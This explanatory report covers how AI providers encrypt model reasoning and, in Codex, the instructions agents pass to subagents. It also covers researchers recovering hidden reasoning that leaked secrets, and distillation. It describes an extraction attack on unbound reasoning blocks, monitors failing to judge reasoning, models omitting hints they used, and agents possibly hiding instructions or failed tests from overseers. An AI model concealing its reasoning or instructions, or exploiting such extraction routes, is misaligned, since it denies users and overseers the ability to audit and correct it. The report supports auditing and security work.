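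Anthropic also requires developers to return Claude's reasoning blocks, so a company that builds an agent on either service has to store and send data that its staff cannot read. If the company keeps full logs of its requests, the logs will also contain the ciphertext.

### What summaries are good for

In the conversation about the delayed flight, a decent summary would probably show how Gemini interpreted the noon departure time. If it reported that the flight now left at noon and the taxi should therefore come at ten, the developer could see the assumption and make the flight function return clearer data. A summary answers many debugging questions like this one faster than pages of raw text.

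Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, doubts that most people would get more from the original. He told VentureBeat that DeepSeek's R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem, and that most users can't understand such text. His cynical explanation for OpenAI's secrecy was that people would otherwise notice how incoherent the reasoning was. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, made a similar guess about Anthropic in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, saying that what users saw would alarm them.

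Kambhampati also questions whether the raw text explains anything. In several experiments, models trained on false reasoning paired with correct results solved problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning. The reasoning steps may therefore not be what produces the results.

He compared a summary to the clean solution a teacher presents to the class after solving a new problem with many false starts. Students learn more from the clean version, but someone who wants to know how the teacher found the answer needs the scrap paper.

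An auditor is in that second position. A model's remark that a situation looks like a test may be one sentence in a long piece of reasoning about something else, so a summariser can easily leave it out. Anthropic promises that its summaries keep the "key ideas", but these may not include what matters to the auditor.

### Comparing summaries with the hidden text

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) estimates how much the summaries cut. It calculates the length of GPT-5.4 mini's hidden reasoning by subtracting the visible output from the model's token counts. The typical summary was about 592 tokens long, and the hidden reasoning was typically about 4.2 times as long as its summary. The calculation excludes cases where the summary was empty.

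A second study, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), directly compares Claude's hidden reasoning with the summary on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, and reports that the reasoning is about five times as long.

A short summary may still include everything important, because reasoning is often repetitive. The differences in content are more worrying. One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, where the model was deciding how to format its answer, and left out all the mathematics. The researchers attributed such faults to a weaker model summarising a stronger one, as the developer on Google's forum also suspected.

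In 9 of 18 pieces of reasoning from Claude Opus, the model stated the answer before deriving it. The derivation in those cases may be a justification for an answer the model already had, rather than how the model reached it. A summary that put the same steps in a sensible order would hide this evidence.

These findings come from few examples. The researchers used a language model and Claude Code to find suspicious cases, then checked the pairs by hand, and they do not report how often summaries mislead. A fair test would take a random sample of requests and have people mark what each summary dropped or distorted. The providers could easily run this test because they have both the reasoning and the summaries.

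Raw reasoning can also omit information that the model used. Anthropic gave models hints and checked whether their reasoning mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. When the hint involved information the model had apparently obtained without authorisation, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

An accurate summary can't include a hint that isn't in the reasoning. Someone reading only summaries of Claude's reasoning in that test would have learned of the hint at most 25% of the time, and less often if the summariser sometimes left it out. The figures are for models from early 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

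Even complete and honest reasoning may be too hard for its reader to judge. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a security test in which a panel of language models, acting as monitors, failed to judge the reasoning reliably even though they were given the correct answer. The paper acknowledges that human experts or monitors with software analysis tools might have done better. This is an argument for letting several kinds of reader see the original, because everyone who reads a summary instead depends on what one cheaper model understood.

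Summaries also make poor records. Claude receives its original reasoning, decrypted, rather than the summary, and the server ignores any text a developer adds to an empty summary field. The customer's log therefore contains a readable summary that didn't affect what the model did next and an encrypted original that did, and only Anthropic can check whether the two match.

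## Codex encrypts the instructions that agents give each other

In June 2026, OpenAI began encrypting the instructions that one model instance writes for another in Codex, its coding tool. Customers had been able to read these instructions until then. When a developer asks Codex to fix a bug or add a feature, it sends the request to a model on OpenAI's servers. The model replies with commands, which Codex runs on the developer's computer. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, running commands is one of the most common things Codex does and potentially one of the riskiest. In an ordinary project, Codex therefore starts with no network access and can write only inside the project folder.

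Codex also keeps a log of each session on the developer's computer. The log records the developer's requests, the commands the model ran, their output and which files changed. Developers go back to it when something breaks, and some companies collect the logs for security reviews. The program that writes the log is open source, so anyone can check what it records.

### Encrypted compaction

The log already had gaps before June. One was the model's reasoning, which reaches Codex as ciphertext. Another came from compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long coding session eventually reaches that limit, so compaction replaces the conversation with a shorter state that lets the model continue.

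When a session nears its context limit, OpenAI's server condenses the earlier conversation into a block of ciphertext. Codex stores the block, which it cannot read, and sends it back with the next request. The blog post *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) cites OpenAI engineer Bolin's January 2026 explanation of Codex, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, for its account of compaction. In July, a developer on Hacker News pointed out that the compaction service had been returning "a giant encrypted blob" for at least five months.

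Unlike encrypted reasoning, encrypted compaction hides the summary that the model works from in place of the original messages. The developer still has those messages in the log. Suppose a developer tells Codex at the start of a session not to edit the billing folder, and three hours later Codex edits a file in it. The log contains the instruction and the edit, but the developer can't tell from it whether compaction dropped the instruction or the model had it and didn't follow it. If the summary were readable, the developer could check whether it included the instruction.

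OpenAI may have encrypted this state to protect the model's hidden reasoning. If the server uses that reasoning when it condenses a conversation, a readable version would reveal some of it.

### The change of June 2026

Codex can split a large job among several model instances. The developer talks to one of them, the parent agent, and the others are subagents. OpenAI's May 2026 documentation page *Subagents* suggests asking Codex to review a code change with one subagent for each of six concerns, including security, bugs and test flakiness. Codex waits for all of them and then combines their findings. In May 2026, it started subagents only when the developer explicitly asked.

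A subagent works in its own context, so the parent has to tell it what to do. Until June, the log recorded these instructions as the parent wrote them. *Codex Is Still Open Source* gives the example entry "Review the authentication changes and report regressions."

On 5 June, OpenAI merged a code change titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads" (pull request 26210). It applied to MultiAgentV2, the newer of two systems that Codex agents use to communicate, and covered the three kinds of message that carry work from one agent to another. A "spawn_agent" message creates a subagent and gives it its first task, "send_message" passes something to an existing subagent, and "followup_task" gives it more to do. OpenAI did not change the older system, MultiAgentV1.

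An instruction now takes this route:

1. The parent model, on OpenAI's servers, writes the task in ordinary text as part of a call to start a subagent.
2. The server encrypts the task and sends the call to Codex on the developer's computer.
3. Codex stores the ciphertext in the log and starts the subagent by sending the same ciphertext back.
4. The server decrypts it, and the subagent reads the task in ordinary text and begins to work.

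Codex never has a readable version of the instructions. The log entry has one field for readable content, which is now empty, and another for the ciphertext. An example in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) begins with "gAAA", as Fernet ciphertext always does. This fits the cryptographer Matthew Green's guess that OpenAI uses Fernet for its reasoning blocks.

| Part of the session | Log before the change | Log after it |
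|---|---|---|
| The fact that the parent started a subagent | Readable | Readable |
| The subagent's first task, later messages and further tasks | Readable | Ciphertext |
| The subagent's tool calls, commands and their output | Readable | Readable |
| The subagent's code changes and final result | Readable | Readable |
| The models' raw reasoning | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| The state left after compaction | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |

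The change shipped on 8 June in Codex 0.138.0, when MultiAgentV2 was still an experimental feature that most people did not use. On 14 July, version 0.144.4 made MultiAgentV2 compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two larger models of that generation. The smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed on the older system, and its instructions remained readable. On the same day, OpenAI merged another change that removed task descriptions from the list of running agents, so developers could no longer see there what each subagent was working on.

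For a while, GPT-5.5 used MultiAgentV2 even when developers had explicitly switched MultiAgentV2 off. Vaughan, who writes a blog about Codex, still listed GPT-5.5's agent instructions as encrypted on 17 July, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI had apparently moved the model back to the readable system.

Several developers told OpenAI that subagents failed to start because the server could not decrypt their instructions, sometimes even when the parent and subagent used the same model. A developer who hits this error has no readable copy of the task to pass on by hand. Developers also cannot give the encrypted task to another company's model, because only OpenAI's servers can decrypt it.

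### A subagent deletes the wrong file

Suppose a developer asks Codex to remove a project's unused configuration files. The parent agent starts a subagent, which lists the folder, searches the code for a few file names and deletes "payments.yaml". The project still needed that file, so customers can no longer pay.

The log records the developer's request, when the parent started the subagent, the search and the deletion. The text between the request and the search is encrypted, and it could contain at least three different instructions. The parent may have told the subagent to delete "payments.yaml", and the subagent obeyed. It may have named "payments-old.yaml", and the subagent mixed up the two files. Or it may have written something vague like "clean up the config folder", and the subagent had to guess what to delete.

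Each of these has a different remedy. If the parent chose the wrong file, the developer should change the project information the parent receives, usually by editing the file of standing instructions that Codex reads at the start. If the subagent misread a correct instruction, the developer might use a stronger model or require approval before subagents delete anything. If the instruction was too vague, the developer should add a rule that the parent must name files exactly. Before June, the developer could have read one line in the log to find out which remedy to apply.

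The developer still has some evidence. The subagent's final report might mention that it deleted the file "as requested", and its commands might suggest what it was looking for. The developer could also ask the parent what it told the subagent, and the parent might well repeat the instruction correctly, since its own earlier messages are presumably part of the text it receives. But both models would be describing their own conduct after the fact, and the developer has nothing to check their accounts against. Running the job again doesn't help much, because the parent may word the instruction differently the second time.

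The same gap affects people who are not debugging. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a security team that wants to know whether a parent agent passed a password or an internal address to a subagent, and a team that needs to see how the parent divides up the work in order to improve its standing instructions. Vaughan also worries about European rules on keeping logs, though the relevant duties do not apply until December 2027.

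### Remizov's proposal for an audit copy

On 13 June, five days after the encryption shipped, Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, opened issue 28058 in Codex's public repository. In the issue, titled *Regression* (programmers' term for something an update has broken), he reported that the change removed the readable record of tasks from versions after 0.137.0 that had MultiAgentV2 switched on.

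*L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, a French news report, quotes him as joking that nobody wants to build Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, and then be unable to audit what it does. He accepted that OpenAI would keep sending encrypted instructions to subagents, but asked that Codex also keep a plaintext copy of each instruction for the developer to audit.

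Remizov also built it, in a modified version of Codex that lets the developer choose among three policies: encryption alone, as OpenAI has it; encryption plus the audit copy; or readable text throughout. His version shows the task in the terminal when the parent assigns it, records which agent sent each message, and keeps the copies when the developer closes and resumes a session. It limits each copy to 8 KiB, roughly 8,000 characters of English, to stop the log from growing without bound. Most instructions should fit, though a parent that pasted a large file into a task would exceed the limit.

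Codex cannot make the readable copy itself, because the server encrypts the instruction before Codex receives it. According to the French report, a required second field would carry the readable text. The parent model would presumably fill in both fields, and the server would encrypt only one.

This design has a weakness that Vaughan, who calls it sound, does not discuss. If the model writes the text twice, the two versions can differ, either by mistake or because the model is hiding something. The developer would then be relying on text that the subagent never saw, much as someone reading a reasoning summary relies on text other than the reasoning itself. OpenAI could avoid the problem by having its server make the readable copy from the same text that it encrypts.

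Even an imperfect copy would have helped explain the deleted file. If the copy named "payments.yaml", the developer could be fairly confident that the parent agent had chosen the wrong file, since it is unlikely to misreport an ordinary mistake. The copy would be weaker evidence if the model might be deceiving its user.

Other developers looked for ways around the encryption. The simplest was to use Luna, a less capable model. Vaughan describes another, in which the developer runs two Codex sessions instead of one with a subagent. The first session writes its recommendation to a file, and a script gives the file to the second as an ordinary prompt. The developer can read everything, but has to build and maintain the coordination that Codex would otherwise provide.

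Two of Vaughan's other suggestions probably fail because they assume that the readable task reaches the developer's computer. One is to set Codex to ask for approval before it starts a subagent, so that the developer sees the task in the approval prompt. The other is to have a small script record each call before Codex carries it out. If the server has already encrypted the task, as *Codex Is Still Open Source* describes, the prompt and the script's record would contain only ciphertext. Vaughan acknowledges this risk for the script but not for the approval prompt.

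### What OpenAI has said, and the guesses

OpenAI has confirmed the change but has not explained it. The pull request gave no reason, and The Decoder found no explanation in July. The company clearly meant to hide the text, because its programmers also removed the previews of encrypted tasks from the display. Vaughan reports that an OpenAI contributor wrote on the issue that "the protocol remains under development" and declined the requested changes.

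The change is also in tension with OpenAI's post about how it uses Codex internally. In it, OpenAI writes that security teams need records that explain an agent's behaviour, and that it keeps such records so that it can "understand and audit what the agent did". OpenAI has the key, so it could read its own agents' instructions in such an audit, but its customers can't read theirs. OpenAI sells large customers a Compliance Platform for exporting records, but by mid-July it had not disclosed whether those records include readable instructions.

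Everything else about the motive is a guess by outsiders. The most popular guess is that OpenAI wants to prevent copying. Commenters on Hacker News suspect that it trained Sol and Terra to divide up work well and does not want competitors to train their own models on the resulting instructions. Others think the encryption is aimed at unauthorised resellers, who pass their customers' Codex traffic through their own servers and can collect it.

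Preventing copying is a plausible reason for the encryption, but it gives little protection. OpenAI publishes the general instructions that it gives to parents and subagents in its API. A competitor who wants examples of how Sol divides up a job can ask Sol to write the plan as an ordinary answer, as Vaughan's two-session method does. The answers, commands and code in the log are also useful for training, and OpenAI leaves them readable. Encryption would make it harder to collect real instructions in large numbers, especially for a reseller with thousands of customers, and that may be all OpenAI wants from it.

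The Decoder offers privacy as a simpler explanation. OpenAI may have applied to messages between agents the method that already lets it avoid storing customers' reasoning. This explains the choice of method better than it explains why customers can't read the instructions. Before June, the instruction was stored in readable form on the developer's computer and Codex sent it back when needed, so OpenAI did not have to store it then either. A company has to encrypt the state it hands to customers only if it has already decided that they should not read it.

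*Codex Is Still Open Source* mentions two more possible reasons for the encryption, which are that OpenAI wanted to protect the messages from tampering or to make its multi-agent services consistent. Neither requires secrecy. For example, the server could use an integrity tag to detect tampering with a readable instruction.

Remizov's proposal helps separate these motives. An audit copy would barely interfere with OpenAI's aims if it cared only about privacy, tampering or a uniform design, because the encrypted message would still travel as before. If OpenAI wants to stop competitors from copying, an audit copy would defeat the purpose, because they could read it. Vaughan overlooks this when he writes that the proposal would preserve whatever protection OpenAI is after. OpenAI's reluctance therefore supports the copying explanation, but only weakly, because a company still redesigning a feature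 has other reasons to turn down additions.

### Hidden thought and hidden instruction

OpenAI's reasons for hiding a model's reasoning do not automatically apply to the instructions that agents give each other. Reasoning guides the model's own next step, whereas an instruction directs another agent, which may run commands on the customer's computer.

In 2024, OpenAI argued that it had to leave its models' reasoning unpolished so that it could monitor it. That argument doesn't apply well to instructions. A subagent needs clear and complete instructions to follow, so a company has good reason to train its models to write them well. Instructions are more like answers, which customers can already read, than like private thoughts.

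The worry about alarming content may justify hiding a model's reasoning, but it is a reason to show customers the instructions that agents give each other. A customer who reads that a model considered hiding a failed test and decided against it may be frightened for nothing. If a parent agent tells a subagent to hide a failed test, however, the customer needs to know, because the subagent may do it.

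In OpenAI's defence, instructions to a subagent can resemble hidden reasoning. A subagent is often another instance of the same model, and in OpenAI's API the parent can pass it the whole conversation so far. The instruction is then like a note that the model leaves for itself. A single agent doing the same job would have made that note in its hidden reasoning, which the customer would not expect to read. One Hacker News commenter thinks OpenAI has begun to see subagents as an extension of the chain of thought.

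The comparison fails when Codex has to act. Starting a subagent is a tool call, like those in the flight and taxi example. In that example, the app could read the model's request for a 10 AM taxi before booking it, and a developer could have made the app reject bookings at odd hours. Codex has to carry out a call whose main content it cannot read, so a company can't have its software block instructions that contain passwords or ask a person to approve tasks that touch the payment system.

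A company that can't read the instruction can still control what the subagent does. The subagent's commands are readable, Codex can ask for approval before running them, and the limits on file and network access still apply. These controls are enough for many mistakes. A company that blocks all deletions would have kept "payments.yaml" whether or not it could read the instruction. The audit copy matters most for errors made up of permitted steps, such as correctly rewriting the wrong part of a program.

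The loss also grows as agents delegate more. In OpenAI's API, subagents can create their own subagents, with no fixed limit on the number of levels. If a parent gives a job to a subagent and the subagent gives part of it to another, two hidden instructions separate the developer's request from the command that did the damage. The developer then has to work out from the agents' actions alone which of the three went wrong.

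### The feature since August 2026

The 356 changes in Codex version 0.145.0, released on 21 July, included work to stabilise MultiAgentV2. Issue 28058 was still open on 27 July, with 27 interactions and no official response from OpenAI (Vaughan, 2026).

Codex 0.147.0, two versions later, included a change titled "Support plaintext collaboration tool messages". The title suggests that Codex can now handle unencrypted messages between agents when it receives them. This is less than Remizov asked for, because the server decides whether a message arrives encrypted. The change alone would not let users of Sol and Terra read the instructions again.

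The same version included a change to "preserve delegated tasks across remote compaction". Apparently a subagent could lose its task when OpenAI's server condensed its conversation. A developer whose subagent went off course this way could not have read either the task or the condensed state. Another change lets developers write standing instructions, such as "never delete files", that reach every subagent directly, without depending on the parent agent to pass them on.

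In November, the API was still encrypting the messages. OpenAI offers the API's multi-agent feature as a trial with GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and all the GPT-5.6 models. The feature's guide includes a sample response in which the parent starts a subagent. The subagent's name and the setting for how much of the conversation it receives are readable, but the task is encrypted. Although the guide describes the API and not Codex, the two use the same names for the three kinds of message, so the guide is good but indirect evidence of how Codex still works.

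In the API sample, the subagent's message back to the parent is also encrypted, which it was not in Codex in July. Developers may still get much of the same content, because OpenAI's sample programs print the subagents' ordinary text as it arrives. But the API does not support reasoning summaries when several agents are working, so developers don't get those. The multi-agent feature also turns on automatic compaction separately for the parent and each subagent, so a long job with three subagents can leave the developer with four condensed states that nobody outside OpenAI can read.

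Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no audit copy among the changes in versions 0.166.0 to 0.170.0, which OpenAI released between 29 October and 18 November. The notes for most of these versions give only the main changes, so a small one could be missing. The notes for 0.168.0 mention a setting that turns off subagents, for developers who don't want them. With that setting, one agent does all the work, so the log contains no hidden instructions.

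## Secrets found in published agent logs

Researchers share the session logs of AI agents so that others can check or continue an experiment, and programmers sometimes upload them to a public repository with the rest of a project. Logs from Codex and similar tools also contain the model's encrypted reasoning, which the people publishing them can't read. In 2026, outsiders showed that the encryption protected this reasoning much less than it seemed to, and that some of it contained passwords and personal details.

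### Green's weekend project

Matthew Green was connecting an AI agent to Claude when he saw an error about a signature in one of the model's thinking blocks. He couldn't think why anyone would sign a model's thoughts, so he spent a weekend finding out. He published the results on Cryptography Engineering on 29 May 2026.

Green also noticed 12-byte values in Anthropic's blocks. Two common encryption methods, GCM and ChaCha, use a nonce of this length. A nonce is a number that must never repeat under the same key, because a repeat can expose information about both texts. Green thought 12 bytes was probably a bit short. If a server picks nonces at random and encrypts a trillion blocks under one key, the chance that two blocks share a nonce is about 1 in 160,000. The risk grows with the square of the number of blocks, so it is highest when one key serves every customer.

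Green had inferred that the servers used a single shared key because they accepted blocks from other accounts. But a block's header can include a key identifier, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August 2026 follow-up to his work. The servers could therefore hold many keys and look up the right one for each block, which would have produced the same test results. Either way, the servers he tested did not check which account a block came from before decrypting it.

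The number of keys matters to customers with zero data retention because the only stored copy of their reasoning is the ciphertext in their own files, and its secrecy depends on a key they don't control. Green pointed out that a single key, which the company rarely changes, would protect everyone's reasoning. A thief with that key could read any block from any customer. The provider also couldn't destroy the key to make a departing customer's old blocks unreadable, because every other customer would lose access to theirs too. This doesn't break the promise of zero data retention, which covers only what the provider stores.

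Green reported his findings to both companies' bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them. He sent his scripts, "but too late". Anthropic answered that it saw no security implications in replayed blocks or in his other finding, that the length of hidden reasoning can reveal something about its content. It said it might add a warning for developers to its documentation.

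Anthropic's answer was reasonable, given that Green called the project a hobby and had mostly failed to get secrets out of the blocks. He still urged both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, though he could not say what harm would follow if they didn't. On 11 August he added a note to Cryptography Engineering saying that European researchers had turned his idea into a working attack.

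### What the public logs contained

Alexander Panfilov and seven colleagues, most of them in Tübingen, Germany, could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models because the companies had not tied each encrypted block of reasoning to the conversation it came from.

To find out how recovering encrypted reasoning could affect ordinary users, researchers collected 6,708 agent logs that people had published on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They recovered the text of 315,320 reasoning blocks, all from OpenAI's models (237,209) or Anthropic's (78,111). The privacy results therefore do not cover Google's models, although the recovery also worked on them.

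A language model searched the recovered text for sensitive information and flagged 8.6% of the blocks, often because of placeholders or the names of settings. A second check kept only values that had the form of a real secret or personal detail. This left 1,028 blocks (0.3% of the total) in 328 logs (4.9% of the total). The researchers report second-stage judgements for only 6,950 of the 27,165 flagged blocks, so the true figure could be higher.

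The researchers found 367 distinct items of personal data and 182 distinct credentials, such as passwords and API keys, across all the logs. Some logs came from benchmarks, which are standard tests that often use invented information. One benchmark gives the agent a fictional person's passport, date of birth and payment card, and asks it to do errands such as booking a flight. The researchers therefore also counted the items in logs that did not come from benchmarks.

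| Kind of item | All logs | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, found only in the hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers, such as file paths | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

All nine payment cards and six of the seven government ID numbers came from benchmarks, but 62 of the 69 API keys came from real users' sessions. The 704 items include 279 file or repository paths, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. Snyk, a security company that took part in the research, published its own version of *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that gives the total in a passage about credentials and personal data without mentioning the paths.

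Of the items found, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the same logs, so their owners had already exposed them regardless of the encrypted copy. The other 64 appeared nowhere in the visible text, and 29 of those were credentials or personal data, including 11 API keys.

The researchers give two possible explanations for the 64 items. Users may have removed them from the readable text before publishing, or the model may have produced them from its memory. A recovery error could also produce the same result, since one wrong character in a long key would make it differ from the visible original.

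The recovered text may not match the original exactly, although its length was usually close to the token counts the companies reported. In benchmark runs, where the researchers knew what information the model had been given, the fictional person's name and address appeared in the reasoning of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It is also unclear how many of the credentials still worked. The second check counted a well-formed key as real even if the log described it as revoked, and it also counted doubtful cases as real.

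The researchers expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones, because companies' agents handle more sensitive material. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### Redacting text that nobody can read

Before publishing a log, a careful developer searches it for secrets, by eye or with a program that recognises the format of an API key, and replaces them. Neither method works on ciphertext, so the developer can remove a password from every readable message and still publish a copy of it in an encrypted reasoning block.

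When a user asked an agent to clean up a session, the model often searched the history and listed the sensitive values in its reasoning to work out what to remove, which added another copy of them to the log. In one log, GPT-5.2 Codex was preparing a project for publication on GitHub, and its hidden reasoning contained the API keys it needed to remove. In another, a user pasted an API key into a conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model repeated the key in full in its reasoning, then noted that it should not repeat the key in its answer.

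Some of the personal data belonged to people who may never have used the AI. In one passage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works through prices and commissions for named people who appear to be a hair salon's clients.

Since users can't edit the blocks, the researchers recommend deleting them before sharing a log. This doesn't matter if people will only read the log, but anyone who continues the session loses the model's earlier reasoning. Keeping the blocks is also risky for the person continuing the session, because the blocks can contain content that person can't check.

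Deleting the blocks now does not remove copies that others have already downloaded. Raymond (2026) advised developers who had published such logs to check them for credentials and change those credentials if necessary, in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, an article for the Japanese technology site ASCII. Personal details in the logs, such as a client's name and address, cannot be replaced in the same way.

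The provider could also retire the key that protects the old blocks, so that its servers would no longer decrypt them. The researchers call this the only remedy for logs that are already public. It would also stop customers from continuing their own old sessions, so the researchers suggest a transition period in which customers who prove that a session is theirs can get its blocks reissued under a new key.

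### Binding and its price

Before publishing, the researchers reported the problem to the three companies, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face, and deleted the secrets they had recovered. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers' method of recovering reasoning soon stopped working. The researchers write that the providers had seen no security implications when Green came forward in May, but according to Green, only Anthropic gave that answer.

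The remedy is binding, most simply by tying each block to an account. The server includes the customer's account identifier in the data covered by the block's integrity tag, and when the block comes back, it compares that identifier with the account making the request. The server doesn't have to store anything, so this also works for customers with zero data retention. The researchers could not see why the companies hadn't done this from the start.

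Binding a block to its conversation is harder, because developers have good reasons to change conversations. They start a new branch partway through, condense old messages or switch to a cheaper model. If a block depended on the exact text of everything before it, any of these changes could make it useless. The researchers propose a looser link, in which each block carries a hash, or short fingerprint, computed from the user, the session and the previous block. A block in the wrong session would fail the check, but the server could drop old blocks and still verify the order of the rest. They concede that this would make recovering the reasoning harder but not impossible.

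Anthropic chose the stricter version, in which nothing before a reasoning block may change. It first applied the rule to accounts created from 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse from new accounts. The rule applies to every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its November 2026 models.

Suppose a customer of an online shop gives the wrong order number in the second message of a long chat, and the shop's software corrects the number in the stored conversation. The model's reasoning after that message no longer matches the conversation before it, so by default the next request fails with an error. The shop's developer can instead have the server discard the mismatched reasoning, and the model continues without it. Anthropic warns that this can use many more output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap.

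The rule also affects software that doesn't correct mistakes. Many programs condense long conversations themselves, insert temporary reminders or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic offers replacements for these, including a compaction service that condenses conversations on Anthropic's servers instead of in the customer's software. OpenRouter, a reseller, tells its customers that Fable 5.1 ties reasoning to the preceding conversation, but that enforcement depends on which provider runs the model.

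Tying blocks to accounts can also lock users out of their own sessions. In *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports reaching a usage limit while signed in through ChatGPT and switching to an API key from his personal organisation. The server rejected the session because its blocks came from a different organisation. He started again and pasted in the context by hand, but this lost information. Another participant suggested deleting the reasoning from the log stored on his computer. Anthropic is less strict. It drops such blocks without an error and links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation.

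Rejected blocks had already caused trouble for developers on 23 January 2026, when blocks from one cloud platform stopped working on another, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026). Anthropic advised customers not to mix its own service with Amazon's and Google's. After the repair, blocks from the affected hours could still cause errors on a different platform, because customers' software kept sending them back.

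The Claude service's account check protects reasoning blocks from only four models, all newer than those in the study. Developers who published logs from older Claude models should therefore still treat any credentials in them as exposed, even though the researchers' method no longer works. Snyk describes the fix as restricting a block to the conversation and model that produced it, but Anthropic still lets newer Claude models read blocks from many older ones so that customers can switch models without losing the reasoning.

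### Who carries the risk

The researchers blame the decision to hide reasoning as well as the missing checks. The companies encrypted reasoning largely to protect their own models, and customers ended up storing private information they could not inspect. The researchers write that a design that hides users' data from them but lets strangers extract it "provides neither privacy nor security". They also doubt that binding can fully solve the problem, because a model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it and might repeat anything it reads. They therefore consider encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best.

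Anthropic addresses the problem by limiting where an encrypted block works. It says the account check is partly meant to protect leaked transcripts, while its rule about edited conversations is mainly a defence against distillation. OpenAI has added similar checks, and according to the researchers, Google's service no longer allows the reasoning to be recovered this way either. All three companies still encrypt the reasoning.

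The numbers support the companies more than the researchers' conclusion suggests. If the reasoning had been readable, the 64 hidden items would have been visible to anyone reading the logs, and many of the people who published the other 640 would probably have missed them too. Encryption with proper binding protects people who publish logs without checking them. It protects careful developers less, because they would have found and removed the secrets if they could have read the text. They now depend on the provider's checks, which they cannot test.

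The researchers suggest that providers consider eventually leaving the reasoning of older models unencrypted. At a minimum, they want providers to tell customers when personal information enters hidden reasoning and explain what protects it. To notify customers, a server could scan the text before encrypting it and mark any block that seems to contain a password or an address. The scan would miss some secrets, but developers could delete the marked blocks before publishing a log, and competitors would learn almost nothing about how the model reasons.

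## The July 2026 extraction campaign and the case for secrecy

In early July 2026, while Panfilov and his colleagues tested whether they could recover hidden reasoning, other people were trying to take it from OpenAI through thousands of accounts. OpenAI linked some of them to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. OpenAI disclosed the campaign on 30 September, and in November it published an experiment on how much a competitor could gain from the exact reasoning. Much of its current case for secrecy depends on these two publications.

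### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, on the responses. Training adjusts the student token by token to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that developers can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

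Much distillation is ordinary practice. Companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that help business customers do the same. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each found Chinese companies using their models to train competing ones, and that each treated this as a breach of its terms of service. The companies call this adversarial distillation.

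A student model can learn from another model's answers alone, but it may learn more from the reasoning behind them. Suppose a program crashes about once in every thousand runs, and the teacher model finds the cause. Its answer may be a single corrected line, while its reasoning might list four suspected causes, the tests that ruled out the first three, and a wrong turn that it noticed and reversed. Training on that reasoning also shows the student how to search for a cause. The security firm Xint considers raw reasoning, with its abandoned approaches and corrections, much richer training data than final answers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

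Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit comes from the reasoning itself. One reason for doubt is Kambhampati's point that models trained on false reasoning can do just as well. Another is that many developers follow distillation with reinforcement learning. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that studies comparing the two methods conflict, which makes it hard to tell what makes a leading model's reasoning valuable.

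### The commercial argument and the safety argument

The commercial argument for secrecy is that developing a model is expensive, and a competitor who copies its abilities avoids much of that cost and can then charge less or give its own model away. OpenAI was already thinking about price competition in July, when its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that open-source models were not "magically cheap", according to Semafor.

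Copyright gives the companies little help. The Substack post *distilling the arguments down* explains that raw model output is mostly not copyrightable under current US law, and that any copyright would belong to the customer who obtained the output. The companies therefore depend on their terms of service, but these are hard to enforce against someone who signs up under a false name from another country, so the companies have a reason to hide the text, which doesn't require going to court.

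OpenAI puts more weight on safety. Its November post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, argues that a student model can learn advanced abilities without inheriting the safeguards that limit their use. A model that helps defenders find weaknesses in software could also help attackers exploit them, and a copy might answer requests that OpenAI's model may refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made the same argument in February and called the copying of reasoning one of the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

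An experiment with a different kind of refusal gives this argument some support. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that was 45 points more censored on questions sensitive to China than on matched control questions, across 76 pairs. The student models became better at financial reasoning but no more censored than the American model they had started from, so they gained the skill without the restriction, as OpenAI fears. However, the experiment concerned finance, and refusing to discuss Chinese politics is not the same as refusing to help with a cyberattack.

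In that experiment, the student models kept the character of the model they started from, so whether a copy is dangerous depends largely on the developer who makes it. A careful competitor could distil a model illicitly and add its own safeguards, which would harm OpenAI's business without causing the danger OpenAI describes.

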